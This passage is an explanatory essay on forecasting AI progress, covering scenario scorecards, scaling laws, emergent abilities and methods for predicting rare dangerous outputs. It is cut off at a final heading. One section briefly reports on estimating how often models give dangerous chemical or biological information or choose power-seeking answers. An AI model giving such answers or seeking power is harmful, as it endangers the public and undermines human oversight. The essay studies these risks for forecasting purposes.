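Daniel Kokotajlo used a more systematic method in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he wrote his best guess about the next year, treated that guess as if it had happened, then guessed what would happen the year after, and so on.

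His technical reasoning went like this:

1. A model that predicts text well can learn to produce useful text, which gives you chatbots.
2. A chatbot can write notes to itself while working towards a better answer. People now call this chain of thought.
3. Several models can divide up a job and check one another's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build them as agent frameworks.

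To him, each step was the obvious thing to try once the previous one worked. He got the order and most of the timing right, though he says he was lucky with the exact years. He also expected training runs costing more than $100 million, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He took his estimates of model size from trends in Cotra's earlier work, so his predictions did not rest on judgement alone.

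The method's weakness is that mistakes accumulate. If a story has four steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. Kokotajlo never claimed that everything in his story would happen. He values the exercise partly because it raises questions that nobody has asked. When he reached the mid-2020s in the story, for example, he had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having any, and that this answer wouldn't last because users would want something more interesting. He now considers this guess partly right.

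In 2025 an independent grader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged each one:

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 (54%) were correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every plainly wrong prediction scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo made his clear errors when he went beyond what most experts believed. The grader thought his technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society, and that he had underestimated AI's capabilities.

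The largest error concerned propaganda. Kokotajlo expected AI to produce far more of it, and expected technology companies to use AI to steer and censor political discussion. People who disliked this would move to platforms of their own, until by 2026 American liberals and conservatives were using separate sets of technology. In 2021 he had thought that many technology companies were openly on the left and were moderating their sites accordingly. He extended that trend, and then several companies gave up the practice or changed sides. The later steps had depended on it, so they failed too. (Other political forecasts have failed for reasons that belong with the forecasting of social effects.)

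Kokotajlo's record on persuasion is less clear. Collier argues that people rarely change their core political beliefs and that developers have found it surprisingly hard to give a model partisan views. Kokotajlo agrees that he was probably wrong overall, but says the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but if unnoticed propaganda counts as support, his prediction is hard to disprove.

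Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but almost all of them were late. Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo replies that he predicted no self-driving cars and no AI-driven growth in GDP by 2026, and that more people use chatbots than he expected. One wrong forecast about factories doesn't settle this, but it shows that someone can be good at predicting the next step in software and still be wrong about construction.

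### How AI 2027 is doing

Kokotajlo used the same method with several co-authors for *AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025. It contains more numbers than the earlier essay, which makes it possible to ask how fast events are moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that a measure is changing as fast as the scenario said, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure from Lifland and Kokotajlo (about 65% in February 2026 and 75% by July) conceals large differences:

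- **Programming tests were slow.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue was fast.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value was slow.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, but in the scenario the leading companies reached that level in June.

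Slow progress on SWE-bench surprised other forecasters too. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. But the same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while the scenario's revenue forecast was nearly right. Programming scores alone would not have shown how quickly customers were starting to pay for AI.

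The average depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and got between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider those figures a worse guide. There was also some doubt about what they had predicted, because the graph they published alongside the scenario contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

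In the scenario, fully automated coding arrives 21 months after April 2025, which begins the takeoff, and superintelligence arrives after 33 months. At 65% of this pace, they would take about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff, and in February their AI Futures Model gave a later takeoff, between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

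Some events came earlier than the scenario predicted. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, a level of hacking skill that an AI in the scenario reaches in early 2027. The overall pace therefore can't be applied to each part of the scenario, and people who relaxed about security because overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace would have been unprepared.

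### Odds on ten tasks

Cotra tried something closer to ordinary forecasting. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She rescored them on August 13. (By March her separate forecast for the time horizon of software tasks already looked too low.)

| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
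|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
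| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

The Olympiad result was the clearest. Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 in July, a year after the leading models had all failed the sixth problem. The games result took more interpretation. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence treats as close enough to a child's time.

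Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached by the middle of August doesn't show that on its own. She gave five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies five successes by the end of December, or about three by the middle of August if they arrive at an even rate. A pace 40% faster would give a little over four by the middle of August. A strict grader would count two, and a generous one four. Cotra's conclusion makes more sense as a judgement about individual areas, above all mathematics, where AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen real open questions.

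Even the final count in December will be a weak test of her accuracy. If her probabilities are right and the tasks are independent, the total will be four, five or six about 78% of the time, but many less accurate forecasters would also predict a total in that range. Her format is still clearly better than the Anthology's, because each forecast has a deadline, has a probability, and describes something one could watch an AI do.

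After Cotra announced that AI had in effect met her target for a mathematics paper, several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, but she had written "write a paper" in the forecast. She also notes that her whole list is biased, because she picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who does well on such a list may still be too optimistic about how well AI will do ordinary work.

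### Who does the grading

Most people who grade these forecasts have some connection to them. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. The grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" was independent, but spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland.

Forecasters are most tempted to grade their predictions generously when the predictions have no numbers. Although measurable progress was at 65% of the predicted pace in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of their qualitative predictions on schedule. Their scenario had programmers giving instructions to AI agents through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They doubted this was especially common, but gave themselves credit because people were using agents more autonomously. That is a fair reading, but a hostile grader could have marked the prediction wrong.

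The labels used to score predictions can also hide failures. An outside tracker listed 27 of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as "emerging", nine as not yet testable and only four as behind. But the tracker's author says most of the scenario's capability predictions are running late.

Two graders sometimes judge the same prediction in opposite ways. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The independent grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss because developers trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

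Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" has produced similar disagreements. In this June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an AI arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026 one reader had Claude check the main claims and Gemini criticise the results. The clearest miss in that review was revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion, though about three months remained. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so whether the prediction was correct now depends on whether the revenue of several companies counts.

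Another scorecard found that Aschenbrenner had also been wrong to expect openly available models to stop being competitive, since the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leaders. It rated his forecasts for capabilities, the growth of models and spending as on track, and his forecast of AGI by 2027 as undecided. Readers disagreed about the arms race. One saw no evidence of it, while another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive but that the Chinese government wasn't making a great effort to help them.

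Using AI as the grader doesn't remove the problem. The person who graded Kokotajlo's essay also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, score the predictions, and its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. It even graded a prediction about 2030. o3-mini was weak by current standards and couldn't search the web, but the stronger models that helped Cotra in August also disagreed. Claude Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone writing about it, while OpenAI's Sol was against counting this. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment but settled on "unclear".

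### Prophets picked out afterwards

People went back to "What 2026 Looks Like" because its predictions had turned out well. Nobody checks the forgotten essays of 2021, so the ones that get attention will make the method look more reliable than it is. Suppose 200 people each make ten independent predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right. The chance that a given person gets at least nine right is 11/1024, or about 1%, so on average about two of the 200 will do so by luck, and readers who see only those two will think they are experts.

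Luck of this kind can't easily explain Kokotajlo's record, because his predictions were much more specific than calling a coin flip. But plenty of close observers have done badly, so access to the newest systems evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September at the latest, which didn't happen. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code, so Amodei was too early and had generalised from an unusual company. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now.

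Following AI closely may even make people react too strongly to the latest release. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of imminent AGI spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, faded in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026. According to the article, AI had simply become a little more useful every month. If so, these swings reflected mood much more than changes in the rate of progress.

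A better test is how accurate successful forecasters' next predictions are. Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* after many of the predictions in his earlier essay had come true, but before that essay received most of its praise. Nobody could have selected the new scenario for its results. It predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures, but has been roughly right about the direction of events. That record is worse than the first essay's reputation would suggest, but much better than one would expect from luck.

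Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this should count in favour of the rest of *AI 2027*, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". "What 2026 Looks Like" covered the changes from models that predict text to chatbots and then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, systems that keep learning while they work, new designs, and AI research that speeds itself up. Kokotajlo expects so many changes to be harder to predict, even though the scenario covers fewer years.

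## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Before paying for an expensive training run, AI developers often predict the large model's error from much smaller models. They train a series of small models, measure each one's error, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the measurements. The prediction can be very accurate, but a model's error is only loosely connected to what it will be able to do.

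### Fitting the curve

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the right token typically got a probability of about e⁻², or 14%. As training compute grows, the loss tends to follow a simple curve:

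L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute and L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The numbers a and b determine how far the loss is above L₀ and how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer trains three models and counts compute in units of the smallest run:

| Compute | Measured loss | Loss above L₀ |
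|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 1.0 and the second lowers it by 0.5. If each further hundredfold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, the remaining reductions add up to 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so L₀ is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The gap between the loss and L₀ halves with every hundredfold increase, so b = log 2 / log 100 ≈ 0.15. For a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest test run, the predicted loss is 1.5 + 2 × (10⁸)^−0.15 ≈ 1.63.

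Now suppose the developer set up the middle run slightly badly and measured 2.55 instead of 2.50. The same calculation gives an L₀ of 1.24 and a forecast of 1.50. An error of 0.05 in one small run causes an error of 0.13 in the forecast. Real fits use many more than three runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Kaplan and Hoffmann

The scaling laws that made the method famous came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Loss fell smoothly with model size, with the amount of data and with compute, provided that the other factors weren't holding it back. When compute was the bottleneck, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. (Their formulas had no L₀, although they noted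 that the curve had to flatten out before reaching zero.)

Developers also wanted to know how to divide more compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for data. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much data.

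Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that model size and training data should grow equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla was better on a large range of tasks. The conference version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*, reports that it scored 67.5% on MMLU, about seven points more than Gopher.

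So the leading developers had been training their models on too little data, partly because they relied on a scaling law that fitted its own experiments well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers later traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, including which parameters to count and whether to readjust the training settings at each size. A smooth fit is good evidence about larger models trained in the same way, but much weaker evidence that this way of training is the best one.

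### OpenAI's test on GPT-4

The best-known public test of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. GPT-4's final loss was on the predicted curve, but OpenAI showed this only in a graph and gave no figure for the error.

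OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It took the negative logarithm of the success rate on each problem and extrapolated the average of these, rather than the success rate itself, because the average fell along a power law as compute increased. For example, if the average halves from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5, the typical success rate rises from 14% to 37% to 61%.

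OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. OpenAI says its forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This result was impressive, especially because OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished. But the method takes the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. The test therefore couldn't show whether one can predict an ability that small models lack entirely.

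Extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction on another task, Hindsight Neglect. The task is to judge from the odds whether someone was right to take a bet, when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got bigger, which is why a contest for finding such tasks had selected it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why abilities are harder to predict than error

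Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, so the oddities of individual words mostly cancel out. But a particular ability may depend on very few of them. Two models can have almost the same loss and still differ substantially on a task, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

Scoring adds another difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 28%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model is more confident in the right answer but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster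 has to know how the probability of every option will change.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Prediction is hardest for emergent abilities, which seem absent until a model reaches a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of examples. In the GPT-3 family, scores on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

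An instructive case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it did better than chance. Extrapolating from the earlier flat results would therefore have given a wrong forecast, as would accepting the developers' explanation for them.

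Some methods of using a model also start to work only at larger scales. It is now standard practice to ask a model to write out its reasoning before answering, but this helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A researcher who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

Wei and colleagues point out that these thresholds aren't fixed. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with up to 8 billion parameters worse and helped only at 68 billion. Another group soon achieved the same improvement in smaller models of a different design. A forecaster who relies on a threshold from one family of models may therefore be wrong about another.

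### The measurement reply

A sudden jump in a score doesn't have to mean a sudden change in the model. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
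|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the model appears to improve steadily, from eight correct steps to nine and a half, but its score on a test that credits only complete answers rises from 11% to 60%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many emergent abilities. They reasoned that if loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, and the chance of getting a whole answer right is that chance raised to the power of the number of tokens. In this simple model, the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law, as OpenAI found on HumanEval. Forecasters can predict a jump of this kind if they measure the small models finely enough.

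In tests of GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition, the jump in performance became a smooth improvement when scoring counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. The number of test questions also mattered. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so a short test can make a weak ability look like no ability. On a longer test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

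They then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. That percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench results used those rules anyway. For a more direct test, they took tasks on which the performance of LaMDA, a Google model, had seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by the probability LaMDA gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

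They also produced a jump on purpose. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters, a skill that improves gradually with size. When they gave credit only if a network got every image in a set right, the measured improvement became sudden.

### What the reply doesn't explain

Schaeffer and colleagues noted that they hadn't ruled out emergent abilities in language models. Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

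Luck in training seems to matter as well. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and tested it on adding longer numbers. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, one can at best forecast the chance that a training run will produce the ability, and a company usually trains its largest model only once. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

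The reply also matters less to people who need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run. If models go from writing 11% of programs correctly to writing 60%, their usefulness has jumped, regardless of how they changed internally.

The reply is more useful for explaining a rise in scores afterward than for predicting it. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while the scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict where the scores would start to rise. To make that prediction, a forecaster needs a measure that changes early, a forecast of that measure, and the relationship between the measure and the score. That relationship is usually unknown until some model has succeeded at the task.

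### Borrowing evidence from other models

One way to get more data is to use models that other people have already trained. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed the following approach:

1. Collect the scores of many public models on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few underlying numbers can summarise most of the scores.
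2. Within each family of models, work out how those numbers rise with training compute.
3. Work out how the ability of interest depends on the same numbers, and extrapolate.

Comparing public models costs little and covers a wide range of models, but it lacks the control of an experiment because the models differ in their data, their design and what their developers did after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that models with similar training compute can perform very differently because of that later training. Some developers also train on questions resembling the tests, which can make scores look more predictable than they are. If newer models get more of this training, part of the apparent effect of compute is actually due to time.

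### Moving the jump within reach

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the hardest case, a task on which every existing model is only guessing. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task, and found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher pretraining loss. Weaker models can therefore show the jump from guessing to succeeding, and with more examples the jump appeared in even weaker models.

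They model a jump as a flat line that bends upwards when the loss falls to some level E. They estimate E for different numbers of fine-tuning examples D and fit the curve E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c. Then they extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. E at that point is their forecast of the loss at which models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks where the answer was already known, the forecasts were within 0.1 units of loss, and often much closer. But an error of 0.1 can mean a large difference in compute. With Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes (2.0/1.9)²⁰ ≈ 2.8 times the compute. In some cases the method worked with models that had only a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. That would give a useful year's warning if developers quadruple their training compute every year. OpenAI predicted much further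 ahead when it forecast GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

The method also needs examples with known answers. These exist for school mathematics but are harder to imagine for running a company or carrying out a research project. Researchers can only test for an ability they have thought of.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree about how predictable task scores are. The most discouraging result comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

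Small changes in the set-up mattered too. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and on three of those the two studies found different patterns. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Some irregularities have simple explanations, however. One task seemed to have no trend in the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of sizes, with none above a billion parameters.

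Other attempts have been more successful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the pretraining budget, without using the loss, and finds that accuracy is predictable on several popular benchmarks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for the length of the text that the model receives, and its predictions match the scores of modified versions of Meta's Llama 2 models well.

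*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from how other models' scores changed during training. The network's forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of model that weren't in its training data.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the successful forecasts mostly concern scores that are already changing, and an average error of two points can include a few large misses. If scores stay flat on most tasks, predicting no change will usually be accurate, but it will fail on the tasks where a new ability appears.

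The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues suggests that some earlier failures came from careless experiments. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how quickly the network adjusts to its mistakes. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate, even though their smallest models had only 4 million parameters. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

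Good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe, though. The laws held up over about a factor of ten in model size, but beyond that, repeated estimates diverged because each had a different L₀, as in the invented example above. The researchers ran into this problem when comparing two designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, the parts that keep a network's internal numbers in a manageable range. When they gave each design its own L₀, they forecast that the worse design would overtake the other at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they assumed a common L₀, the same measurements led them to forecast that it would stay behind.

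The researchers also rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss. A researcher who keeps the data fixed can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. This doesn't help much with forecasting a commercial model, because its developer will probably have changed the data.

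### Rare behaviour in widespread use

A model can also surprise its developer without getting any bigger, because far more people use it than tested it. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 requests will almost certainly produce no dangerous answers. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

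In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from small tests. They measure the probability that each request will produce a bad answer, rather than recording whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the danger comes mainly from the few highest. As the number of requests grows, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero along a power law.

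Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of requests grew tenfold. The law predicts that it will keep halving, which gives 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who had never seen the model give a bad answer would learn that it would probably give one once it was widely used.

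The researchers used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how likely a model was to provide it in response to the worst of 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, it was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Forecasts that are too low give a false sense of security. The researchers also predicted how likely models were to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. But those answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

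The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Companies handle billions of requests a day, so forecasting from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating a thousand times further than the researchers did. They expect the method to work at that scale, but this is hard to check. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test ones, whereas people trying to misuse a model change their approach when one fails. Each forecast also applies to only one model, so a developer has to repeat the measurements for the next one.

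### What happens after pretraining

Scaling laws for pretraining were more useful in 2023 than they are now. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions, the version fresh from pretraining did as well on average as the finished one. Predicting the result of pretraining was therefore close to predicting what the finished model would know. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly came from work done after pretraining, although more pretraining still helped.

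Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. L(C) does not include this stage. Developers can fit a separate curve to it, but that curve will depend on which problems they choose and how they reward the answers, and both can change from one model to the next.

The formula also leaves out elicitation, including the tools a model can use and the extra computation that helped GPT-5.4 Pro outscore GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath. One forecaster outside OpenAI used scaling laws to predict GPT-4 and later concluded, in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, that the approach's biggest weakness was leaving out advances in method, such as GPT-4's ability to take images as input.

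Outsiders also lack more basic information. When OpenAI published its successful forecast of GPT-4, it declined to reveal the model's size or training compute. The graphs in its report set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the smaller models' compute as fractions of that. Without the actual compute figures, nobody outside the company can place the next model on the curve or say how much compute a given ability took. This is one reason many outside forecasters plot test scores against release dates instead.

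## Extending trends in test scores and task length

A model's release date is a crude substitute for its training compute, but outsiders know it, and it also reflects the better algorithms and later training that scaling laws leave out. Forecasters who plot scores against release dates assume that compute, algorithms and later training will keep improving together at about the same pace. They also have to choose a scale for the scores and a starting date for the trend, and both choices can change the forecast a great deal.

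### Log-odds

A straight line fitted to rising percentage scores eventually passes 100%. To avoid this, forecasters usually convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), extend a straight line on that scale, and convert the result back into a percentage.

A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020, and a score of 4% means odds of about 0.042. Going from 2% to 4% therefore multiplies the odds by 2.04. Multiplying the odds at 10% by the same factor gives 0.227, a score of 18.5%. On the log-odds scale, both steps are about 0.71 long, although the first gains 2 percentage points and the second gains 8.5. The step from 96% to 98% is also this long.

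This scale suits a benchmark with many problems of medium difficulty and fewer very easy or very hard ones. On such a benchmark, a steadily improving model will gain points slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

Scores on multiple-choice tests need to be corrected for guessing. GPQA Diamond is a science test with four options per question. According to Epoch AI, Claude 2 scored 35% on it in July 2023 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. Guessing alone gives 25%, so Claude 2 was about 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A forecaster who uses the raw 35% will underestimate how much models improved.

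### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, so it needs no such correction. In early December 2024 the best score was about 2%. Days later OpenAI's o3 reached 24%, and a year later the best score was 40.7%. Someone extending the trend at that point could have started from either of the 2024 scores:

| | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in December 2024 | −3.89 | −1.15 |
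| Log-odds in December 2025 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Gain per year | 3.52 | 0.78 |
| Expected gain by mid-September 2026 | 2.49 | 0.55 |
| Forecast for mid-September 2026 | 89% | 54% |

The result was 94%, so the first forecast was fairly good and the second was poor. But the data for 2025 gave no reason to prefer either. Starting from 2% treats o3's leap as part of the normal pace and assumes more such leaps will come, while starting from 24% treats it as a one-off. The forecast from 2% is also sensitive to the exact starting score, because small differences near zero are large in log-odds. A first score of 1% would have given a forecast of 93%, and a first score of 3% would have given 86%.

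Even the faster trend gave too low a forecast. Reaching 94% took a gain of 3.13 in log-odds in eight and a half months, or about 4.4 per year. Faulty problems in the original test may explain some of the shortfall, by making the trend look slower than it was. If, as a rough assumption, a third of the problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score was 67%, and a model that scored 40.7% was solving 61% of the sound problems. Adjusting all three scores in this way raises the two forecasts to 96% and 76%.

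### Combining many benchmarks

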